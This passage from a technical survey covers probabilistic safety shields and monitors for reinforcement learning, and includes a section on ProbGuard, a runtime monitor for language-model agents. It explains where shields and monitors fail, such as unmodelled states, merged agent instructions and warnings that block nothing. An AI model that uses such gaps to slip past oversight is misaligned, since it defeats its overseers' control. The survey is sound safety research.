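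Learned shields therefore need an extra assumption. Usually, the designer is assumed to know which transitions are possible (the model's graph) but not their probabilities. The alternative is to assume that every possible transition has probability at least p_min. If the lower ends of the confidence intervals for the next states seen so far add up to more than 1 − p_min, any other transition would have probability below p_min, which the assumption rules out. With a 5% error probability for this one interval, Clopper-Pearson rules out a crash on the main path after 368 safe trips if p_min = 0.01, and after 3,688 if p_min = 0.001.

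If the graph is unknown, the allowed error probability must also be divided among more transitions, because any state might follow any other. A Pac-Man model with 4,624 states has over 21 million possible transitions per action. If the assumed graph lacks a real transition, or p_min is set too high, collecting more data in the same way does not restore the guarantee.

### The worst case within the intervals

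To find the minimal risk in an interval MDP, value iteration has to consider every distribution that fits the intervals. Each pass updates every state that is not bad by

Vk+1(s) = the smallest value, over the actions a, of max Σ P(s′) · Vk(s′)

where the maximum is over all distributions P that fit the intervals for s and a. The controller chooses the action, and an imaginary adversary then chooses the probabilities.

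The adversary cannot simply take the upper end of every interval, because the probabilities must add up to 1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a fast way to find the worst distribution by sorting the next states. For a risk, the procedure gives every next state its lower end, then hands out the remaining probability in order of danger, filling each state up to its upper end before moving to the next. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes:

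| Next state | Interval | Risk from there | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.05 to 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Damaged wheel | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Next junction | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

The lower ends of the intervals add up to 0.75. In the worst case, 0.10 of the remaining 0.25 goes to the crash and 0.15 to the damaged wheel. The action's worst-case risk is then 0.15 + 0.25 · 0.4 + 0.60 · 0.1 = 0.31, compared with 0.25 at the midpoints. The extra computation per pass is little more than a sort.

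This calculation treats every state and action separately, so its upper bound on the risk is valid but can be loose. For example, if a steady side wind endangers either the left-hand or the right-hand route, but never both, the adversary may still make both dangerous. For the delivery robot, the separate treatment does not loosen the bound, because a higher crash probability is worse on every stretch.

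### A budget shield for learned models

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extended their budget shield to such models in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The controller again proposes a distribution d over actions and a budget b′(s′) for every possible next state. The shield now requires the average next budget to fit the present budget under the worst transition probabilities:

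Σ d(a) · max Σ P(s′) · b′(s′) ≤ b

The outer sum is over the actions a, and the maximum is over the distributions that fit the intervals for a. Each next budget must be at least the worst-case minimal risk of its state.

If u is the upper end of the interval for c, the robot can take the first shortcut with probability at most (0.2 − u) / (u · (1 − u)), provided it then stays on the main path. The table assumes an observed crash frequency of 0.1 and 95% confidence.

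| Trips | Upper end, Hoeffding | Largest shortcut probability | Upper end, Clopper-Pearson | Largest shortcut probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.236 | No shield exists | 0.176 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.143 | 0.47 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.114 | 0.86 | 0.106 | 0.99 |

With 100 trips and Hoeffding's interval, the last stretch alone might exceed the limit, so no policy is provably safe. More data makes the shield possible and then gradually less restrictive.

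If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the true average of the next budgets is at most the worst-case average, so the earlier safety proof by induction over the number of steps still holds. Therefore, with probability at least the confidence level, every policy the shield allows meets the limit on the real system, both during and after training.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also proved that the best policy under the shield approaches the best safe policy as the intervals shrink. The possible loss depends on how far the learned distributions can be from the true ones, how long these errors accumulate, and how much slack the safest policy leaves below the limit. Their bound is too loose to predict the loss in practice. If the discount factor is 0.99, the slack is 0.1 and every learned distribution is within 0.001 of the truth, the bound allows a loss of about 80% of the range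 of possible returns, even without the terms for errors in the minimal risk. At a distance of 0.00001, it allows about 5%.

### What the experiments add to the proof

The experiments used two versions each of media streaming, the bomb grid and Pac-Man. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator for each state-action pair and built Clopper-Pearson intervals with an overall confidence of 95%. They trained PPO under four shields. One used the exact probabilities, one used the observed frequencies, and two were robust shields, one with knowledge of the graph and one without.

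The shield built on observed frequencies often yielded high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields stayed within the limit. With few samples, they kept the risk well below it and yielded lower rewards, which approached those of the exact shield as the samples increased. In some settings, such as a Pac-Man game where moves sometimes go wrong, the smallest samples were too small to build a robust shield. The version without the graph also needed enough samples to rule out unseen transitions.

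The measured safety is weak evidence for the robust shields, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. The ordinary Pac-Man task limits the probability of a violation to 0.05, but a controller with twice that risk would complete 15 episodes without a violation about a fifth of the time. One of the bomb-grid tasks has a limit of 0.01, which 15 episodes are too few to test. The case for the robust shields' safety therefore rests on the proof. The experiments are more informative about how much reward is lost to caution and how the shield that ignores uncertainty fails.

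### Combining confidence with risk

A statement such as "with 95% confidence, the violation probability is at most 0.05" contains two probabilities. The confidence level concerns the data, and the limit concerns the run. If the intervals miss the truth with probability at most α, the chance of a violation over both sources of randomness is at most

α + (1 − α) · p

In the worst case, a violation is certain whenever the intervals miss the true values. With a shield limit of p = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the overall risk can then reach 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.0975, almost twice the limit. A designer who wants an overall risk of at most 0.05 could lower the shield's limit to 0.04 and raise the confidence to 99%, which gives 0.01 + 0.99 · 0.04 = 0.0496.

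For the robot, an overall limit of 0.2 leaves little room because one shortcut has a risk of 0.19. The designer can allow the shortcut with certainty only if α is below about 1.2%, no matter how many trips the data include. With a confidence of 99.5%, the shield's own limit must be about 0.196, and the required number of trips rises to about 270,000 by Hoeffding or 66,000 by Clopper-Pearson.

Adding the two probabilities also obscures the fact that the designer collects the data only once, so an unlucky dataset affects every run of every robot that uses the resulting shield. A fleet operator may therefore want a much higher confidence level than the per-run limit would suggest. Neither probability covers errors that more data cannot remove, such as those from a sensor that misreports the state.

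### Shields from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the designer has only old logs and no simulator. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* covers this case. A known or estimated baseline policy produced the logs, and the task is to improve on that policy without further trials. Galesloot and colleagues assume the MDP's graph is known and use Hoeffding's inequality to build an interval MDP from the logs. They then compute each action's worst-case risk, and their shield allows the actions for which this risk is below a threshold.

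One approach combines the shield with SPIBB, an algorithm that keeps the baseline policy's action probabilities wherever the logs contain too few examples and improves the policy elsewhere. SPIBB assumes the baseline is safe, which may not be true. The shielded version first removes the blocked actions from the baseline and shares their probability equally among the allowed ones. Where examples are scarce, the algorithm uses this filtered baseline instead of the original.

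Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks, the largest a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states. The shield helped most when the dataset was small. In Pac-Man, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all the unshielded runs at every dataset size. However, the main measure was reward, and only unsafe states have negative rewards in these benchmarks. A positive average therefore does not show that a policy meets the limit, although a negative one does show that the policy can reach an unsafe state.

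The guarantee is also weaker than a budget shield's. With 90% confidence in these experiments, each allowed action has an action risk within the threshold wherever some action meets it, but the shield does not account for risks the controller has already taken. More data can therefore make the controller less safe. While the upper end for c is between 0.1056 and 0.2, this kind of shield keeps the delivery robot on the main path, with a true crash probability of 0.1. Once the upper end falls below 0.1056, the shield allows both shortcuts, and the crash probability can rise to 0.271. Galesloot and colleagues saw a related effect in some benchmarks, where the shielded baseline earned less with larger datasets because narrower intervals let more actions pass the fixed threshold.

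A smaller gap is that Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency, but Galesloot and colleagues centre their intervals on a smoothed estimate that adds a few imaginary observations of every next state. Suppose an action has four possible outcomes, one of which has probability 0.99, and the smoothing adds nine observations of each. After 36 samples that all show the likely outcome, the smoothed estimate of its probability is only 0.625. A 99% Hoeffding interval around that estimate ends at 0.90 and excludes the true value, although such data occur about 70% of the time. In their benchmarks, the allowed error probability is divided among so many transitions that the intervals are probably wide enough to compensate for the shift. In a small model with few samples, it would be safer to centre the intervals on the observed frequency.

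### Updating the shield while the controller learns

A robot that learns while operating starts with neither a simulator nor a useful set of logs. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues present a method for this situation in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The method takes the graph as given and counts transitions as the controller learns. By default, it re-estimates the model and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

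They compared three estimators. One produces a single smoothed estimate of each probability, and another produces Hoeffding intervals. The third, their default, comes from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022). It starts with a wide interval, weighted as if it already rested on a few observations. By default, this weight ranges from 5 to 10. The estimator uses the upper value if new data agree with the interval and the lower value if they contradict it, so an interval can widen again when the data change.

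These intervals shrink much faster than Hoeffding's, but they have no confidence level. If the robot's estimator starts with an interval from almost 0 to 1 and then sees 100 crashes in 1,000 trips, the new interval is about 0.099 to 0.109. Its width falls in proportion to 1/N, while the random error in the observed frequency falls only with 1/√N. If the true crash probability is 0.1, an interval computed from 1,000 trips contains it only about 40% of the time. But these intervals make the shield usable early, whereas the Hoeffding intervals sometimes never became precise enough for any action to meet the threshold.

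### How caution can prevent learning

A robust shield cannot distinguish a dangerous action from one the controller has rarely tried. If it blocks a rarely tried action, the controller never collects the data needed to show that the action is safe.

Suppose a controller has taken route A 1,000 times with 80 failures, and route B 20 times with none. The shield takes the upper end of each route's 95% Clopper-Pearson interval as its worst-case risk, which is about 9.9% for A and 16.8% for B. Both exceed the threshold of 5%, so the shield falls back to permitting the action with the lowest worst-case risk and any others within one percentage point of it. It therefore permits A and blocks B. If the true risks are 8% and 2%, the robust shield confines the controller to the more dangerous route. Each further trip on A then narrows its interval and widens the gap between the two worst-case risks.

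Surprisingly, robust estimates did not lead to safer policies in Brorholt and colleagues' aircraft environment. Their explanation is that the controller found an imperfect route early, and the shield then kept it there because alternatives with less data looked worse.

An optimistic shield assumes the most favourable probabilities in the intervals. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield allows it. With the optimistic shield, the controller can try unfamiliar actions until the data show that they are dangerous, but some of these trials will cause safety violations.

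The method of Brorholt and colleagues uses the robust shield by default, but at each step the controller has a 5% chance of picking a random action from all those available, including ones the shield blocks. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the controller eventually stopped exploring once it had found one acceptable route. This made little difference in some environments, but in two others, the gravity environment and "antlion", the controller missed more promising routes. In antlion, an ant has to get past a predator, and the closer the ant gets, the more likely it is to slip towards the predator.

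With this exploration, the shield's guarantee does not hold during training. In a 100-step episode, the chance of at least one unrestricted random action is over 99%, and nothing limits how risky that action is. In practice, training in most environments caused about as many violations as training with a shield that had the exact probabilities. In the gravity environment, the final policy without a shield was unsafe in 99.2% of runs, compared with 3.9% for the default adaptive shield. The method can therefore make learning much safer, but a designer cannot say in advance how safe it will be.

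The timing of the updates also matters:

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft: unsafe runs | Antlion: reward | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | −10.74 | −2.32 | 0.0% |
| 500 | 10.5% | −10.46 | 2.95 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 5.27 | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 6.06 | 12.92 | 8.2% |

In these three environments, waiting longer to update gave higher rewards or, in the aircraft task, fewer unsafe runs. This is probably because every action looks about equally bad before the first update, so the fallback allows most of them and the controller gathers varied data. An early update imposes strict rules based on little evidence. But waiting made the final policies in the gravity environment less safe, and in a fourth environment the reward was highest with updates every 500 episodes.

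### Reusing the same confidence

Repeated updates also weaken guarantees that hold for a single dataset. A 95% interval computed after 100 trips has at most a 5% chance of excluding the true value, and so does one computed after 200, but the chance that at least one of them excludes it can be higher. Kueffner and colleagues proved that, for some transition probabilities, updating a standard interval after every observation will with probability 1 eventually produce an interval that excludes the true value, however small the error probability allowed each time. They found this problem in most earlier work that alternates between sampling a model and analysing it.

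If the number of updates is fixed, the designer can divide the error probability among them. For ten updates at 95% confidence overall, each gets 0.5%, and by Hoeffding's inequality the robot needs about 96,500 trips instead of 59,400 before the shield can allow a shortcut with certainty. If the number is unlimited, the shares can shrink with each update so that they still add up to 5%.

Kueffner and colleagues recommend confidence sequences, intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously. A designer can then update the model at any time, or stop when the result is precise enough, without weakening the guarantee. On average, their methods needed about a fiftieth as many samples as the only earlier sound method they knew of. That comparison was for estimating the probability of reaching a goal, but a shield could use the same intervals.

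The problem can occur even if the shield never changes during training. A designer who cannot build a shield from 1,000 samples may collect more and try again, using a 95% confidence level each time, until the construction succeeds. Confidence in the final shield is then below 95%, because the designer stopped when the data looked favourable.

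## Imperfect perception, changing conditions and incomplete models

With enough samples, a learned shield's intervals converge to the true transition probabilities. More samples do not help if the shield uses the wrong state because of a perception error, if conditions change after the designer collects the data, or if the model's states do not represent the cause of a crash.

### Perception that returns a set of states

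A robot that relies on a camera can only estimate its state. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) have the perception component return a set of states instead of a single best guess. Their shield allows an action only if its risk is within a fixed threshold in every state of the set.

They build these sets with conformal prediction, a standard method that works with any classifier. Suppose a neural network assigns a probability to each possible state. The designer then

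1. collects calibration images with known true states, which the network has not seen in training;
2. scores each image by 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true state;
3. picks a cut-off such that slightly more than a share 1 − α of the scores lie at or below it;
4. returns, for each new image, every state whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every state that the network gives a probability of at least 0.2.

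If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even for a poor network, which produces larger sets. But the guarantee is an average over images, so if 5% of the images show fog, the sets can miss the true state in every foggy image and still meet a 95% guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only one image at a time. If each set independently has a 5% chance of missing the true state, the chance of at least one miss in 30 steps is 79%. Reducing the chance per step to 0.5% still leaves a 14% chance of at least one miss.

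### When the safe sets have no action in common

Suppose the delivery robot approaches a van that blocks either the left or the right half of the path. The action risks are:

| Action | Van on the left | Van on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Steer right | 0.01 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the only safe action is to steer away from the van. In clear weather, the perception component returns one state and the shield allows one action. In fog, it returns both states, which have no safe action in common, so the safe action set is empty. Scarbro and colleagues call this being stuck. The robot then needs another response, such as taking another picture, stopping or calling a human operator. If the model includes stopping as an action, with a risk of 0.02 in both states, the shield allows only stopping.

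The rule does not account for how likely each state is. If the van is on the left with probability 0.97, steering right has an average risk of about 0.025, which is within the threshold. The conformal shield still blocks steering right whenever the set contains both states. Averaging would block fewer actions, but it needs reliable state probabilities, and a network's own probabilities are often overconfident.

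A second problem arises one step earlier. The shield allows the robot to drive on towards the van, because this has a low action risk in both states if the safest policy then steers to the correct side. But the action risks are calculated on the assumption that the robot will know its state from the next step on. If the fog persists, the robot will still not know its state when it reaches the van, and no action will be safe.

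### The taxiing experiment

Scarbro and colleagues aim for a local guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, an allowed action has an action risk within the threshold, assuming perfect perception afterwards. They have not proved it, because they calibrated on images from random positions on a taxiway, and a robot that follows the centre line sees a different distribution of images. They suggest recalibrating on images collected with the shield in place and repeating the process, but each new shield changes the distribution again.

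With perfect perception, if every allowed action has an action risk of at most p and the controller never gets stuck, the violation probability over n steps is provably at most 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the delivery robot with a threshold of 0.2, the bound over three steps is 0.488. The robot's worst crash probability is 0.271, so the bound holds, but it is far too loose to enforce a limit of 0.2.

In the experiment, a simulated wheeled robot stood in for an aircraft on a taxiway. The network had to recognise 15 states, each a combination of sideways position and heading. Scarbro and colleagues computed the probabilities of failing and of getting stuck in runs of up to 30 steps, with coverage levels (1 − α) of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. Conformal sets generally made failure less likely than a shield that used only the network's best guess. Higher coverage reduced failures further, but the larger sets more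 often left the robot stuck without a safe action. Compared with the best-guess shield, the robot was more likely to complete its run at 95% coverage but less likely at the higher levels, because it got stuck so often.

These probabilities come from a table of how often the network returned each set in each true state, based on about 55 test images per state. The calculation treats errors in successive images as independent given the true states. Low sun or a dirty lens can cause the same error many times in a row, so the real failure probability could be higher.

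### Remembering which states are possible

The conformal shield considers each image separately, whereas the shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses the whole history. The paper models the system as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which is an MDP that also specifies the observations each state can produce. The shield keeps a set of all states the system could be in. After each action, it collects every state the action could have led to from this set, then discards those that could not have produced the new observation. This requires a model of which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities.

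The specification requires the system to avoid the bad states with certainty and reach a goal with probability 1. The shield allows an action only if, from every set of states that could result, some policy can still meet the specification using its observations alone. In the van example, the shield would block driving on into the fog unless the robot could still stop or was sure to get a clearer view before it had to steer. If the robot saw a parked van on the left before the fog came down, the set still contains only that state.

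This method requires a list of the observations that each state can produce. An engineer can write one for a sensor that reports whether an obstacle is within two metres, but doing so for camera images is impractical. Using a classifier's output as the observation does not help if the classifier can confuse any state with any other, because every output is then possible in every state and no observation rules out any state. Conformal prediction tolerates such errors because it allows a set to omit the true state with a stated probability.

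Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid tasks with REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm. On average, the unshielded learner violated the specification in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and it still had 1,023 violations after training. The shielded learner had none. Giving the learner the set of possible states without a shield did not make it safe.

They also removed the shield part-way through training. Switching it off abruptly led to 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards, compared with 27 and 5 when they faded it out. In the Snake experiment described earlier, a learner trained with a shield played badly without one. Removing the shield gradually may reduce that problem, but it does not restore the guarantee.

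### Rules that change during a run

When several rules apply at once, their safe action sets can also have no action in common. Suppose a robot enters a corridor where it cannot turn round, and the corridor ends in a left and a right exit. One rule forbids the left exit and another forbids the right. Each rule on its own allows the robot to enter the corridor, but together they leave it no allowed action at the end.

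Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, build shields for safety rules that become known only at run time. Before the run, they compute the most permissive safe controller for each basic rule. At run time, they intersect the action sets for the rules that currently apply, then remove dead ends with the same kind of backward pass as the classical shield. In the corridor example, the intersection at the far end is empty, so the algorithm marks that state as unsafe and works back from it, which closes the corridor at its entrance. This gives exactly the most permissive controller for the combined rules, at least within the finite grid model they use.

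The test case is a robot that discovers obstacles as it drives. The area it can see is a grid of at least 400 cells, and each cell has a basic rule against entering it. For 400 cells, preparing a shield for every combination of obstacles would require 2^400 shields, but the method needs only 400. Preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the grid. Updating the shield at run time was up to five times faster than computing one from scratch.

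The area beyond the sensors' range could contain anything, so the shield treats all of it as an obstacle and requires that the robot always be able to stay within the area it can see. As the robot moves, some of the unseen area turns out to be free, and the next shield always has a safe action available. This argument holds only if the obstacles don't move. The robot also sometimes got stuck.

Updates were also slow, taking from a fraction of a second to several seconds, while each step of the simulated robot lasted 0.1 seconds. A real robot would have to pause, or use a coarser grid or a faster computer.

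The guarantee covers every disturbance up to a fixed size and involves no probabilities. Intersection would not work as well for probabilistic limits, because risks from different rules add up. If the controller meets each of ten rules with probability 0.99, the chance of meeting all ten could be as low as 0.9.

### Fitting the dynamics during operation

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the safety rule fixed and lets the shield learn about the system's dynamics during operation. An expert writes a model with unknown parameters and uses proof software to prove that the shield is safe for any valid bounds on those parameters. The shield then tightens the bounds as measurements come in.

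In one example, a train must stop before a given point. When the driver commands an acceleration u, the actual acceleration is θ · u + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If the strongest braking command is B, the train is sure to slow down at a rate of at least

b = (lower bound on θ) · B − (upper bound on φ)

The train then needs a distance of at most v² / 2b to stop from speed v. The shield allows the train to accelerate only if it could still stop in time afterwards. Suppose B is 1 m/s² and the train travels at 20 m/s. With initial bounds of 0.8 on θ and 0.2 on φ, b is 0.6 and the shield reserves 333 metres for braking. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05, b rises to 0.9 and 222 metres are enough.

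Each new bound may be wrong because the measurements are noisy. The designer sets a limit on the total probability of error, and each new bound uses up part of it. When none is left, the bounds stay fixed and the train keeps running. The component that chooses which measurements to combine must not have access to their values, since it could then pick the favourable ones. It also must not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

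Feng and colleagues compared this adaptive shield with a fixed one that keeps its initial bounds. Neither shield allowed a crash in any experiment.

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
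| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

In the river task, the robot has to find a bridge using a lamp that lights only a small area. It learned to walk along the bank with the lamp on until it saw the bridge. A cautious shield can block an action for lack of data and so prevent the robot from ever collecting that data. The robot avoids this problem here because it can learn about the dangerous place from a safe distance.

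The shield adapts to an unknown but fixed environment, so it can become unsafe if conditions change. In the train example, θ and φ are constants, and the shield can only tighten its bounds on them. Suppose rain then lowers θ to 0.65 while φ is 0.05. The train now brakes at 0.6 m/s² and needs 333 metres to stop, but the shield still reserves 222. If the train starts to brake at the last permitted moment, it overshoots by 111 metres.

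If the designer knows how fast a quantity can change, the bounds on it can loosen at that rate after each measurement. Feng and colleagues do this for a track whose slope varies with position. A measured slope gives a tight bound nearby, and the bound becomes looser as the train moves on. For changes over time, the designer would need a similar limit on how quickly rain can affect the brakes.

### What the model leaves out

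Calculating a confidence level assumes that one of the models under consideration is correct. The result does not include the chance that none of them is.

Suppose the delivery robot's first shortcut crosses a bridge that is icy on one day in ten. The crash probability there is 0.06 on dry days and 0.46 on icy days, which averages to the same 0.1 as before. The model has no state for ice, so as the logs grow, the interval for this shortcut narrows around 0.1, the correct average. With a limit of 0.2, the shield allows the shortcut, and over the year the route's crash probability is 0.19, as predicted, but on an icy day it is 0.51. If the operator moves the robot to a city where half the days are icy, the route's average crash probability rises to 0.33. More data from the first city would only have made the designer more confident in an estimate that is wrong for the second.

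If the model omits an actor, such as a cyclist who also uses the path, it is missing a transition, and the robot can end up in a collision that is impossible in the model. As with the classical shield, the safety proofs of Carr and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues do not hold after such an omission.

A designer can add a transition from every state to a crash with some small probability u, which reserves part of the safety limit for unknown causes. Choosing u is difficult. At 0.001 per step, this transition alone produces a risk of about 10% over 100 steps. A long record without unexplained crashes supports a smaller value, but only for conditions like those on record.

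### Checking predictions against what happens

The model predicts how likely each next state is, so a monitor can compare these predictions with what happens. A single transition that the model lists as impossible shows that either the model or the sensors are wrong. Other errors show up as unusual frequencies. Suppose the model predicts that the robot's wheels slip in 5% of steps, but they slip 12 times in 100 steps. The model is probably wrong, because if it were right, the chance of 12 or more slips would be only about 0.4%. On the icy bridge, such a monitor might raise the alarm before a crash.

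A model's probabilities for rare events are much harder to check. Suppose the model puts the crash probability at 0.001 per trip and the truth is 0.003. On average, the first crash comes after about 333 trips. Even if the model were right, there would be a 28% chance of a crash by then, so one crash is weak evidence against it, and several crashes will have happened before the evidence is strong.

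Comparing predictions with observations does not reveal some errors. If a child is standing behind a parked van, every prediction about the robot's movement may be accurate until the child steps out. Monitoring also provides no information about actions the controller has not taken. If a camera is mounted slightly askew, the predicted and observed positions can match because both are wrong by the same amount. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system still needs a safe response, which a backup controller provides.

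### Language-model agents

All of these problems occur together in agents built on large language models, which choose actions by generating text. Their next action can depend on the whole conversation so far, and nobody can list every situation they may meet. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), originally called Pro2Guard, learns a small model of such an agent from its recorded runs.

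In the household example, the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no properties, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether its time away has reached the limit. Each combination of answers is one state. The system counts the transitions between states in the recorded runs and adds one imaginary observation to each transition that the expert considers possible. The resulting model is a Markov chain, which has transition probabilities but no choice of actions. During a run, the monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ. It can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

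A shield measures how dangerous an action is if the agent follows the safest policy afterwards. This monitor instead estimates the risk if the agent carries on as usual, so it may intervene while a safe way out is still available. The estimate also depends on the agent's usual behaviour, which can change with a new language model, a different prompt or the monitor's own warnings. After any of these changes, the designer should record new runs.

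Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that is far weaker than current ones.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

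Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 prevented most unsafe runs, but also most successful ones. Warning the agent preserved far more of its usefulness but left about one run in seven unsafe. A warning does not block any actions, so its effect depends on how the agent responds.

The imaginary observations may explain some of the unnecessary stops. Suppose the recorded runs contain only three visits to a state, all followed by safe states, and the expert lists four possible next states, one of them unsafe. The estimated probability of the unsafe state is 1/7, or 14%. At θ = 0.9, the monitor would intervene there even though no recorded visit led to an unsafe state.

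A second test used Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, which is not based on a language model. The monitor warned of the violation in all seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. The longest warning came at θ = 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios it warned less than a second ahead. One of those warnings came only 0.01 seconds ahead, which is shorter than the roughly 0.1 seconds a single check takes.

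Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. They calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to give 95% confidence that the estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true value. The driving scenarios would need between 185 and 1,016 runs, under a weaker guarantee that treats transitions missing from the data as impossible. They acknowledge that neither guarantee covers a poor choice of properties.

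In the stove example, all three properties look harmless if the agent leaves a towel on the hot stove and stays in the kitchen. The properties also omit the agent's instructions. Suppose half the runs that reach a certain state come from agents told to return at once, which stay safe with probability 0.98, and half from agents told to wait at the door for a parcel, which stay safe with probability 0.74. The chain merges them into one state with a 0.86 probability of staying safe. At θ = 0.9 the monitor interrupts both kinds of agent, and at θ = 0.8 it interrupts neither. More runs would make the 0.86 estimate more precise but would not separate the two kinds. The designer could add the instruction as a property, but would first have to notice that it matters. A stove that switches itself off when the kitchen has been empty for ten minutes could enforce this particular rule without a model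 of the agent.

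## Safe sets for continuous states and actions

Speeds, temperatures and steering angles are real numbers, so a controller that sets them has infinitely many possible states and actions. A shield therefore cannot store the risk of every state-action pair in a table and has to describe the safe action set with formulas. Control engineers usually call such a shield a safety filter.

### Moving to the nearest allowed action

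When actions are numbers, the shield usually replaces a blocked action with the nearest allowed one. If the controller proposes the action u₀ in state x, and U(x) is the safe action set, the shield executes the solution of

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over all u in U(x)

This operation is a projection. It leaves u₀ unchanged if u₀ is already in U(x).

For example, let the delivery robot drive along a path one metre wide. Its position y, in metres from the centre line, must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. In each step the robot corrects its position by u, at most 0.2 either way, and bumps in the ground add a normally distributed error w with a standard deviation of 0.05:

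y′ = y + u + w

The shield requires the robot to be on the path after the next step with probability at least 0.999. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 3.09 standard deviations with probability 0.001, so y + u must be at least 3.09 · 0.05 ≈ 0.155 from the edge. At y = 0.4, the safe action set runs from −0.2 to −0.055. The shield leaves a proposed action of −0.1 unchanged, but replaces 0.02 with −0.055, which moves the robot 5.5 cm back towards the centre.

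The nearest allowed action lies on the boundary of the safe action set, so here the robot takes the full 0.1% risk whenever the shield intervenes. A shield that switched to the safest action, as table-based shields usually do, would change the robot's action much more but leave almost no risk.

With obstacles, the safe action set can split into separate pieces, because a robot can pass a post on the left or on the right. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2025) describes each obstacle by its flat sides, and the robot avoids the obstacle if it stays beyond at least one of them. Once the shield has selected a side for each obstacle, the projection is often a small quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. Five four-sided obstacles have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of sides,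 so the method starts with the sides that the robot is already furthest beyond and stops at the first combination that has a solution. The resulting action is allowed, but another combination might contain one closer to the proposed action.

### Sets the system can stay in

Sometimes the projection has no solution. If the robot can correct by only 0.1 per step and a bump pushes it to y = 0.48, even a full correction aims for 0.38, which is too close to the edge. The shield has to keep the robot out of such states.

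A probabilistic controlled invariant set is a set of states from each of which some action keeps the next state inside the set with probability at least 1 − ε. A version with horizon N requires the system to stay inside for N steps with that probability. Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, compute the largest such set by starting with all safe states and removing those from which no policy can stay in the set with the required probability. The smaller set that remains is harder to stay in, so the algorithm repeats the test until it removes no more states.

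If the robot can correct by 0.2, the first pass removes nothing, so the whole path is invariant for ε = 0.001. If it can correct by only 0.1, the first pass leaves the middle 89 cm of the path, the second leaves 78 cm, and the eighth leaves nothing. From the edge of any such set, the robot still has a 2.3% chance of ending the step outside, even with a full correction. Yet a robot that started at the centre and always corrected its position would almost never leave the path. An invariant set must meet the requirement from its worst state, so there may be no invariant set even when the risk from a typical state is tiny.

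### Growing and certifying a set from data

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, build invariant sets for systems with unknown dynamics. In a linear MDP, the designer knows a list of d features φ₁, …, φd, which are numbers computed from the state and action. The transition probabilities are linear in these features:

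P(next state in A | x, u) = Σ φᵢ(x, u) · νᵢ(A), summed over the d features

The weights νᵢ(A) are unknown. The features can be nonlinear in the state, so the physical system need not be linear. Under this assumption, the probability of landing in a given set is also a weighted sum of the features, so the method has to estimate only d weights for that set. Each recorded transition also provides information about states the system has never visited.

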